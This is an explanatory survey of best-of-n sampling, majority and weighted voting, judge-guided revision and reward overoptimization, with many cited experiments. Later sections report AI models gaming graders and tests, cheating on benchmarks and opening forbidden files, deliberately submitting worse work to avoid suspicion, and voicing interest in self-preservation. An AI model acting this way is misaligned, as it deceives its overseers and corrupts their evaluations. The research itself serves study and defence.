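|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems | 1,860 | 69.6% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| AP Calculus | 100 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 100 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 100 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 100 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |

On the MATH problems, the process scorer's lead over the outcome scorer and majority voting grew with the number of samples. The outcome scorer was only slightly better than voting, and its accuracy on the easiest problems fell as the number of samples grew.

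The exam results fit the convergence argument. On the three school-level exams, the model's most common answer was usually right, and choosing the outcome scorer's top-ranked answer instead lowered accuracy. On the contest problems, the most common answer was usually wrong, so even a mediocre scorer had much room to improve on the vote. These exams had only 45 to 84 questions each, so the smaller differences in accuracy are weak evidence.

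The two scorers also had different training data, and the human labels focused on convincing wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models, training both kinds of scorer on the same solutions, and the scorer trained on step feedback still did better. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) generated its step labels automatically, and its process scorer also beat voting and an outcome scorer, by a margin that grew with the number of candidates, up to 256.

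### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments show that either method can be much more accurate than the other. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, tested three open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on five sets of 500 questions. Two reward models, ArmoRM and the smaller GRM, scored 128 answers to each question. Best-of-128 was more accurate than voting in 20 of the 30 combinations of model, question set and reward model, and less accurate in the other 10. The table shows four of the combinations, along with two hybrid methods.

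| Model and test | Reward model | Best-of-128 | Voting | Weighted voting | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | ArmoRM | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU-Pro chemistry | ArmoRM | 56.6% | 43.4% | 45.5% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro chemistry | GRM | 49.0% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | GRM | 78.1% | 75.8% | 36.4% | 78.5% |

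Voting won five of the six comparisons on MATH-500 and none on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. This may be partly because wrong answers are spread over many values when the answer is a free-form expression, but are more likely to coincide when there are only a few options. That can't be the whole explanation, because best-of-128 won five of six on GSM8K, where answers are numbers and can also take many values.

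A scorer can lose nearly all of its value on problems unlike those in its training data. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which writes by repeatedly refining a whole text instead of adding words from left to right. The model solved 6.9% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt. With 32 attempts per problem, at least one was right on 54.1% of problems, and majority voting got 17.2% right. Reranking with a scorer trained on the easier GSM8K problems got about 7% right, hardly better than picking an attempt at random. Reranking worked well when the researchers trained the scorer on MATH problems instead.

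With few samples, the choice of method matters less. In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), voting among eight solutions solved 32.4% of MATH problems, while reranking them with two process reward models solved 32.6% and 33.2%. On GSM8K, the figures were 81.3% for voting and 82.4% and 84.3% for the reward models.

### Votes weighted by score

The most common hybrid gives each sample a vote equal to its score and returns the answer with the highest total. Snell and colleagues' beam search picks its final answer this way. As n grows, weighted voting converges on the answer with the largest value of

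p(a) × average score of the solutions that reach a.

A single overrated solution has little influence on this product. The score can still overturn a popular mistake, but only if the correct answer's advantage in average score is larger than the mistake's advantage in frequency. Suppose the correct answer has probability 20% and every solution that reaches it scores 1, while a wrong answer has probability 60% and scores 0.5. The wrong answer wins, by 0.30 to 0.20, even though every score is exactly right and best-of-n would almost certainly be correct. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves more generally that plain and weighted voting can both have constant regret however many samples they use, even with an exact reward.

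Weighted voting helps most when the scorer is informative but too unreliable to choose alone. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), two reward models did worse than plain voting when used to pick the top-scoring solution, but better when used to weight the votes. There is less to gain from combining voting with a scorer when one is much stronger than the other. Lightman and colleagues found that weighted voting was not noticeably better than their process scorer alone.

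Weighted voting beat both best-of-n and plain voting in 14 of the 30 combinations that Rakhsha and colleagues tested. With Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model that they tested separately, it beat both in 11 of 15. But with GRM on CommonsenseQA, its accuracy dropped sharply, to as low as 36.4%.

Weighted voting, which adds up the reward model's scores for each answer, can choose the wrong answer when scores are negative. If 70 correct solutions score −1 each and 30 wrong ones score −2 each, the totals are −70 and −60, and the wrong answer wins because fewer solutions reached it. Adding 5 to every score changes the totals to 280 and 90, and the correct answer wins. Best-of-n returns the same solution in both cases because adding a constant doesn't change which score is highest. Converting the scores to positive weights before voting avoids the problem.

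Using the model's own confidence in place of a reward model has added little to plain majority voting. Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes by each solution's length-adjusted probability and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for plain voting, because the probabilities were about equal. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested seven confidence-based methods with eight models on five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting. The weighted vote gave the same answer as plain voting 98.5% of the time.

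### The most frequent winner of repeated best-of-n

Rakhsha and colleagues' own hybrid, Majority-of-the-Bests, starts from the observation that best-of-n is itself random. On one question, it might return the correct answer 60% of the time and various wrong answers otherwise. A system that could run it many times and take a vote would be right almost every time. To avoid paying for new samples, they reuse the ones they have:

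1. Generate N solutions and score each one.
2. Draw m of them at random, allowing repeats, and record the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Return the final answer that won most often.

The value of m has to be well below N. With m = N, the top-scoring solution would appear in about 63% of the draws and win all of those, so the result would be the same as best-of-n. Setting m to √N works about as well as a more elaborate rule.

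No actual resampling is necessary. If k is a solution's rank by score, with 1 the lowest, it wins a draw with probability

(k/N)^m − ((k−1)/N)^m.

The method is therefore a weighted vote whose weights depend only on rank, so it works even when scores are negative. With N = 128 and m = 11, the top-scoring solution has 8% of the vote and the top ten together have 59%. A single exploit that outscores everything else would win under best-of-128, but it loses under this method if several of the next-best solutions share another answer.

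A simple model from the paper shows when each method does better. A question has two possible answers, and a solution's score is 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong, plus exponentially distributed noise. If the noise has a mean of 1, best-of-n with unlimited samples multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7.

| Chance that one sample is correct | Voting | Best-of-n | Majority-of-the-Bests |
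|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

The hybrid beats both majority voting and best-of-n when the model is right between 27% and 50% of the time. In that range, the score makes the correct answer win more often than any other, but not every time. Below 27%, the hybrid reliably picks the wrong answer, while best-of-n is still sometimes right.

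Majority-of-the-Bests was more accurate than majority voting in all 30 combinations tested, and more accurate than best-of-n in 23. The other seven were all on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, where best-of-n was more accurate than voting and Majority-of-the-Bests roughly matched best-of-n.

Other hybrids use one method to filter candidates for the other. Cobbe and colleagues let only the solutions that their verifier ranked highest vote on the final answer. Letting the top three to five vote worked best with 100 samples, and letting the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200. *Best-of-Majority* reverses the order by discarding answers that appear too rarely and choosing among the rest by reward. This removes rare answers that exploit the reward model, but also rare correct ones. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) trains a small ranking model on features such as how much the candidates agree.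 With Llama-3.1-8B, it beat voting on question answering and was competitive with it on MATH-500.

### Where voting fails

Majority voting requires answers that a program can match and count. Essays on the same question are all worded differently, so each would get one vote. Votes also split when a problem has many correct answers. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) tested voting on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Different correct solutions split the vote, and voting was about as accurate as a single attempt. Universal self-consistency, one of the baselines in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), instead has the model select the most consistent of its own samples. This makes the model a judge, so its preferences can influence the choice, and all the candidates have to fit into one prompt.

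Errors that samples share are harder to notice because the vote looks decisive. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. On MATH-500, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model match from 38% to 51%. The chance rose in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. But reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors in each mode.

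Majority voting does poorly on hard science questions. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed, though Ding's data came from students' runs that didn't record the exact model version. Althoubi also cites a study by Bahuguna in which voting reduced accuracy on 57% of GPQA problems for one model and 66% for another. Overall accuracy may not have fallen, because voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, but can raise it by 40 points on one that it solves 60% of the time.

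Some correct answers are too rare to win any vote. Lightman and colleagues give the example of a trigonometry problem that the model solved in only 0.1% of attempts, or about twice in 1,860. The process scorer recognized a correct solution, although it missed subtle mistakes in solutions to other problems. More varied samples are more likely to include such rare answers, which helps best-of-n if the scorer is good. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that this variety can also make voting worse by spreading out the votes for the correct answer.

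## Revising against a judge and reasoning for longer

Best-of-n and majority voting choose among answers that a model writes independently. In serial search, a model instead keeps improving a single answer. When a judge guides the revisions, each round has three steps:

1. A language model, the author, writes a draft or revises its last one.
2. A judge, often the same model with a different prompt, scores the draft and comments on its faults.
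3. The author receives the score and the comments and writes the next version.

Best-of-6 sampling can make an answer at most six times as likely as it would be in a single sample. A model that revises a draft five times also writes six versions, but it writes the later ones in response to the judge's comments. If one of those comments is "add more statistics," the chance of getting a draft packed with statistics can go from one in a million to near certainty. Revision can therefore produce answers that exploit a flaw in the judge, even when random sampling would almost never produce them.

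Quality can rise and then fall under revision because a draft has a limited number of real faults to fix. Suppose a draft's faults lower its quality by 2 points, and each revision recovers half of the remaining loss. Each revision also adds padding, which raises the judge's score by 0.3 points and lowers true quality by 0.2.

| Revision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the judge's score | 1.30 | 2.10 | 2.65 | 3.08 | 3.44 |
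| Gain in true quality | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 0.94 |

After the third revision the padding does more harm than the corrections do good, although the judge's score keeps rising.

### College essays revised by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 human-written college application essays. The same model served as author and judge, and each essay went through five revisions. The judge followed a rubric covering conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. Human annotators with a background in the humanities then graded every version by the same rubric. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same revision series.

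With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores and then leveled off, while the human scores fell for the last version. The judge and the human raters agreed strongly only on conventions, where both sets of scores kept rising. On the other criteria, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or fell in the last few.

The researchers also used an "offline" judge, the same model with the same rubric but without the earlier drafts and comments. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so GPT-3.5's general weaknesses as a judge can't explain the gap. Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge share the same blind spots and drift toward essays that both overrate, but the offline judge was the same model and did not overrate the essays in this way. The conversation may have shifted the judge's standard, for example because its context showed that the author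 had followed its advice. If so, a developer could catch much of the inflation by having a fresh copy of the judge score the final draft.

The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores depended heavily on how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. Each saw either one or three, in all four combinations. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one of them saw three rounds.

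GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human ratings of its later drafts went up. This might mean stronger models are less prone to the problem, but two models and 23 essays are weak evidence for a trend.

Another 2024 paper, led by Alexander Pan, studied side effects of feedback loops rather than errors in the score. It describes a model that revised tweets to make them more engaging, as rated by simulated people. The tweets also became more toxic. The score may have measured engagement correctly and left out toxicity.

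### Prompts and weights tuned to a judge

A developer can also revise the instructions that a model receives for every task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that did this automatically for a model that finds defects in code. The optimizer identified the technical terms that one judge favored and added an instruction to open every explanation with them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that this raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the precision of the defect reports did not change.

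A trick in a shared prompt affects every later answer instead of spoiling just one. However, Wahi points out that people can read a prompt and undo a change to it, which is much harder with a model's weights. The judge in this system had also been tuned too narrowly. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

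Training against a judge can produce the same gap more quickly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Google's Gemma-3-12B learned from its own verdicts on its answers to grade-school math problems. One round of training raised the pass rate in three of five runs, once from 65% to 81%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 24%.

A second judge from another company's model family helped little. On one of the inflated runs, the share of wrong answers that a Qwen judge accepted rose from 35% to 62%. A verifier that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers, before and after training. A persuasive argument can't mislead a verifier that doesn't read it, but this method only works for problems the verifier can solve.

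Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it looks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to decide whether agents had exploited their scoring, and the two gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs. People then labeled a small set of runs chosen for their difficulty. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these, and their verdict matched the human label on 18.

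### What judges reward besides quality

The best-known bias is toward longer responses. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken conversation, measured this preference at 17.3% among language-model judges and 12.9% among people. Since people share the preference, some of the judges' preference may reflect real quality.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human annotators in seven languages. GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers by 11.3 points more than the annotators did and Llama-3.3-70B by 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favored them slightly less. When the annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. This figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, so a correction for length that works in one language may fail in another.

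In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with identical content. This bias was larger than their bias toward length. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. The human figure is rough because the sample is small, but the gap is so large that readability probably doesn't explain the four judges' preference.

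Answers can also score higher by sounding well informed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists a bias toward concreteness, a preference for specific details such as numbers and technical terms. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and machine judges. The paper also lists tendencies to side with majority opinion and to overlook faulty reasoning when the final result is right.

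*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows how much the damage from a judge's bias depends on the mix of answers it compares. The judges compared answers to questions about images and tended to choose the more informative one. In the original test set, the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Revision can shift the mix in the same direction, because whoever revises an answer can always add detail, correct or not.

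A judge's bias that looks modest in a single comparison becomes much more visible when the judge picks from many answers. Suppose half of a model's answers use markdown, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both halves, and the judge adds 1 point for markdown. A single answer uses markdown 50% of the time, the winner of best-of-2 63% of the time, and the winner of best-of-16 86% of the time. Quality changes less, with the best-of-16 winner averaging 1.60 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for an unbiased judge. If the favored feature is harmless, selection mostly changes the style of the answers. Quality suffers more when the feature is more common in bad answers, as padding and invented detail may be.

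An author can add markdown to any draft, so they don't need to sample 16 answers to find one in the favored style. But revision can exploit only biases that depend on the text. Many judges also favor whichever answer they see first, and rewriting an answer doesn't change its position. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges stuck with the first position in 15.0% of comparisons and with the second in 4.2%, whereas *Judging the Judges* found almost no such bias in its five models. A developer can cancel much of this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

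Penalizing one bias can lead a model to exploit another. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The models learned to write overlong replies, repeat what the other speaker had said and ask needless questions. A reward based on length led to other exploits. Models exploited the judge both with and without a reasoning step. All the exploits worked less well on the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had considered too expensive to train against.

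### Models that reason about their grader

When an outside judge picks the winner, its errors affect the result whatever the author intended. But nothing scores the intermediate thoughts of a model that reasons alone, so its reasoning optimizes for a proxy score only if the model has learned to pursue that score and has some information about what raises it. Otherwise, extra reasoning might just help it do the task.

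Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test for this. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The test has three steps:

1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards a certain behavior and the company's leadership wants the opposite. Train the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
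3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behavior.

The difference between the two rates measures how much the model favors the grader. The swap is necessary because a model given only the grader's taste might reasonably treat it as the users' taste too.

The researchers ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete the work only by breaking that promise.

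| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completing the task | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The late version also broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, which suggests it already acted as though completing the task was what counted. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests in which the grader and another authority differed over harmless style choices. These versions of o3 were never released, and safety training might have changed the result.

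The model's written reasoning often shows the same aim. On tests designed to reveal it, two of the o3 versions reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to please them in 39% to 42%, so some of these actions came without explicit reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss these cases.

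A model that thinks about its grader won't always try for the highest score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one might look suspicious. GPT-5.5 recognized that it was in a test where the grader's preference conflicted with the users', and it followed the users' preference, so good behavior on such a test may be another way of pleasing a grader.

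Agents can also do this work together. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated the break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents spent days working out together how to make an evaluation's scorer accept cheating.

### Exploits at low and high reasoning effort

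More reasoning could raise or lower the exploit rate. A model that exploits a test on impulse might reconsider if it has time to think, but more time should help a model that exploits the test by working out what the scorer checks.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared low and high reasoning effort in eight settings. In one, a coding problem includes a test with a wrong expected output, so a program can pass every test only by violating the specification. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. For the OpenAI models and Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers used their built-in settings.

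All six models exploited the scoring more often at high effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. The effect was strongest for OpenAI's models. But every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. In the sales task, for example, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales at high effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The two Claude models had their highest exploit rates, or tied for the highest, with reasoning turned off. Their rates were lower at low effort and somewhat higher again at high effort.

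How a model was trained to reason seems to affect its exploit rate more than how long it reasons does. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Training raised the exploit rate in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits with developers doing much of this training on code. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit anything before this training.

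Feedback from failed tests can also lead models to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in standard coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so that any program that passes must have cheated. On the benchmark of real software issues, letting models submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, and raised the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. The reasoning models all worked at medium effort or with a budget of 4,096 tokens, so the results don't show the effect of longer reasoning.

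### Longer reasoning with no grader to please

Longer reasoning can make answers worse even when there is no score to exploit. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant mathematics to simple questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. In its reasoning, the model sometimes came close to the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

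Some of the larger declines are harder to interpret because the researchers did not control how long the models reasoned. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but its reasoning may have run longest when it was already likely to answer wrongly. The decline did not appear when the researchers set the length through the prompt. Similarly, most models did worse on logic puzzles when they happened to reason for longer, but giving Claude Opus 4 a larger reasoning budget improved its accuracy on them.

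In another task, models predicted students' grades from details of their lives. With more reasoning, some models shifted from sensible guesses to relying on details that seemed relevant but were not. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. The failure resembles overoptimization because the model relies too heavily on a misleading signal, but here the signal comes from the problem itself rather than a grader's score. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning.

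The same paper reports a possible safety risk, since Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in preserving itself when it reasoned for longer. It also cites earlier research in which more reasoning generally made models more robust.

Reasoning can also make models more honest. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models dilemmas in which being honest had a downside. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models had to choose between an honest and a deceptive option, either at once or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. They favored honesty about 80% of the time when they answered at once and more often when they reasoned first, and honesty generally increased with the length of the reasoning. This held for several sizes of Gemma, Qwen and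 Olmo models.

The arguments in the reasoning don't fully explain the change. When Yuan and colleagues had another model predict the final choice from the reasoning alone, it was right about 97% of the time for honest choices but only 53% of the time for deceptive ones, no better than chance. Deceptive choices were also less stable. Rewording the question, sampling again or adding noise to the model's internal activations often turned a deceptive choice into an honest one, but seldom did the reverse. The researchers conclude that reasoning moves a model toward its more stable answer, which in these dilemmas was usually the honest one.

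The dilemmas didn't reward deception with a better grade, so this result doesn't conflict with the higher exploit rates at high effort. If reasoning moves a model toward its most stable answer, it could also strengthen a learned habit of satisfying tests. None of these studies varied reasoning length and beliefs about the grader together, which would test this directly.

### Instructions, a way out and access to the tests

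Clear instructions can matter far more than reasoning effort. Zhong and colleagues tried several prompts on impossible coding tasks. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. They also tried letting agents end the task and ask for human help.

| Change | Model | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
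|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of the loosest | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strictest prompt instead of the loosest | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Option to stop and ask for help | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for help | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The first two rows come from short programming problems and the last two from real software issues. Stricter wording had less effect on the software issues, where replacing a loose prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. In their own tests, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly found large improvements for OpenAI's and xAI's models and little or no improvement for the others.

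These results suggest that many exploits happen because the model has no acceptable way to fail. If it has to submit a program and only a wrong one will pass the tests, it can use extra reasoning to find that program. If it is allowed to report the broken test, the same reasoning can lead to an honest answer. Developers usually don't know in advance which tests are broken, so a general option to stop is more practical than a warning about a particular exploit.

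Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, because the models no longer had specific tests to target, but it also made them worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only kept most of the benefit of seeing them and stopped models from editing them, but models could still write programs that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

Newer agents cheat even on tasks that appear possible. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents difficult assignments and planted clues to material they were not supposed to use, such as another candidate's work. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues and used fewer of those they found. But Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models tested, had the lowest score, so greater ability doesn't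 have to mean more cheating.

Prompt reminders, such as an instruction not to cheat, often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. The software around a model also affected how often it cheated. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with its developer's own agent software and 97% with a general-purpose alternative.

A model may reach the right conclusion in its reasoning and still not act on it. In one *CheatBench* task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its skills. After a checking program had rejected seven designs, the model found a file of a colleague's submitted work. According to its reasoning summary, the model concluded that using the file would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look, but its next command opened the file.

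## Search applied on top of a model trained against the same score

Most theory about best-of-n takes the model that generates the candidates as given. In practice, that model has often already been optimized against a reward model. According to the benchmark paper *RewardBench 2* (2025), developers use reward models to choose training data, score answers during reinforcement learning, and pick among samples at inference time. A developer may limit how far training moves a model's outputs toward high scores, then use best-of-n, which moves them further in the same direction.

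### How the two stages combine

Let π_0 be the original model, π_1 the trained one, and π_n the distribution of answers that best-of-n returns when it samples from π_1. The density ratios of the two stages multiply:

π_n(y)/π_0(y) = π_n(y)/π_1(y) × π_1(y)/π_0(y).

Taking logarithms and averaging over the selected answers gives

KL(π_n ‖ π_0) = KL(π_n ‖ π_1) + average of log(π_1(y)/π_0(y)), with y drawn from π_n.

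Suppose training produces a quantilizer, a model limited to the top 1% of its original outputs by proxy score, with their relative odds unchanged. Each of those outputs becomes 100 times as likely, and the KL divergence from the original model is 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 with the same score can then multiply an output's probability by up to 100 again, making it up to 10,000 times as likely as it was originally. The total divergence is 8.2 nats, about the same as for best-of-10,000 from the original model.

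If the original model writes a top-scoring exploit once in a million attempts, best-of-100 alone would return it in about one in 10,000 answers, but best-of-100 applied to the trained model would return it in about one in 100. The limit on training still holds for π_1, but users receive answers from π_n.

The last term of the identity averages over selected answers, so it generally differs from the KL divergence of training, which averages over everything the trained model writes. How it differs depends on the two scores:

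- **The same score:** Selection favors the answers that training boosted most. If training reproduces best-of-100 exactly and the system then applies best-of-100, each stage alone has a divergence of 3.6 nats, but together they reach 8.2.
- **Unrelated scores:** Selection doesn't favor the answers that training boosted, so the two divergences simply add up.
- **Opposed scores:** Selection can undo training. Suppose training raises the share of exploits from 1% to 50%, and a verifier then rejects every exploit and accepts everything else. Selection moves the distribution 0.69 nats from the trained model, but the last term is −0.68, so the result is only 0.01 nats from the original.

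Applying search to a trained model is most dangerous when both stages use the same reward model, or reward models that miss the same errors. Searching against a proof checker or an independent test suite is much safer, because these are not especially likely to accept the mistakes that training encouraged.

Selection also adds little when training has left most of the model's candidates nearly the same. The answers can still be bad, because a model that has converged on an exploit will return it with or without selection.

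### Experiments that combine training and selection

In WebGPT, reinforcement learning added hardly anything on top of best-of-n. Nakano and colleagues offer two explanations. Both stages optimized the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, and reinforcement learning made the model's answers less varied, which left best-of-n less to select from. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

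In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemma 2B on MATH problems by ordinary reinforcement learning against a learned verifier, then used a verifier to choose among the model's answers. The combination performed poorly, which they attribute to reward hacking.

Training can reduce the variety of a model's outputs even when the score is accurate. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, rewarding it for the share of tests its code passed. On CodeContests, its success rate rose from 21.1% to 25.7% with one attempt but fell from 54.1% to 51.6% with 128. A developer who had reliable tests and could run 128 attempts would have done slightly better with the original model.

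Search on top of training can also help a great deal. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) started with models trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to continue a text with a given sentiment. PPO also trains a value model, which predicts the eventual reward from unfinished text. Developers usually discard the value model, but the researchers used it to guide a tree search.

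| Method, applied to the trained model | Success when the target is positive | Success when the target is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 52.4% | 65.3% |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Tree search with the value model | 86.7% | 91.1% |

Human raters also found that tree search achieved the intended sentiment more often. Training for four times as many steps was less effective than searching. But the raters judged the searched texts less relevant to the prompt, by 37% to 44% for positive texts and 30% to 50% for negative ones. Search therefore improved sentiment control partly at the expense of relevance, which the score didn't measure.

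Surprisingly, best-of-50 made almost no difference. If every attempt had a 52% chance of success, 50 attempts would almost always include a suitable text. Either the failures were concentrated on certain prompts, or the value model was bad at judging finished texts.

Whether further selection helps probably depends on how far training has gone. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained against a judge that reasons before it scores. Between steps 320 and 460, the model's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a separate gold judge fell from 803 to 502. The paper cautions that this shows a divergence between judges, not necessarily a decline in human-judged quality. If human-judged quality did decline, best-of-n with the first judge would have started from a model past its peak.

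These experiments don't show how the best n changes with the amount of earlier training. KL divergence can't be used to determine this either, because Gao and colleagues found that a nat of KL divergence represents a different amount of optimization in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Distillation trains a model to produce in one attempt the kind of answer that best-of-n would have selected, which avoids sampling n answers to every question. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a method for this in *BOND* (2024).

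When ties are negligible, best-of-n is the ideal result of reinforcement learning with log u as the reward, where u is the score quantile, and a KL penalty of strength 1/(n−1). A larger n therefore means a weaker penalty.

Because of the logarithm, this reward gives more weight to avoiding bad answers than to finding exceptional ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving from the median to the top. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method harder to hack than ordinary reinforcement learning, though an exploit with the highest score still gets the highest reward.

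BOND combines imitation of selected answers with reinforcement learning on the score quantile to match the best-of-n distribution. Imitation covers everything best-of-n might return but can spread the model's probability too widely, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the likeliest good answers but can destroy variety. Sessa and colleagues describe BoNBoN, a 2024 method from Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, as training the model both to imitate the best answers and to learn from pairs of best and worst answers.

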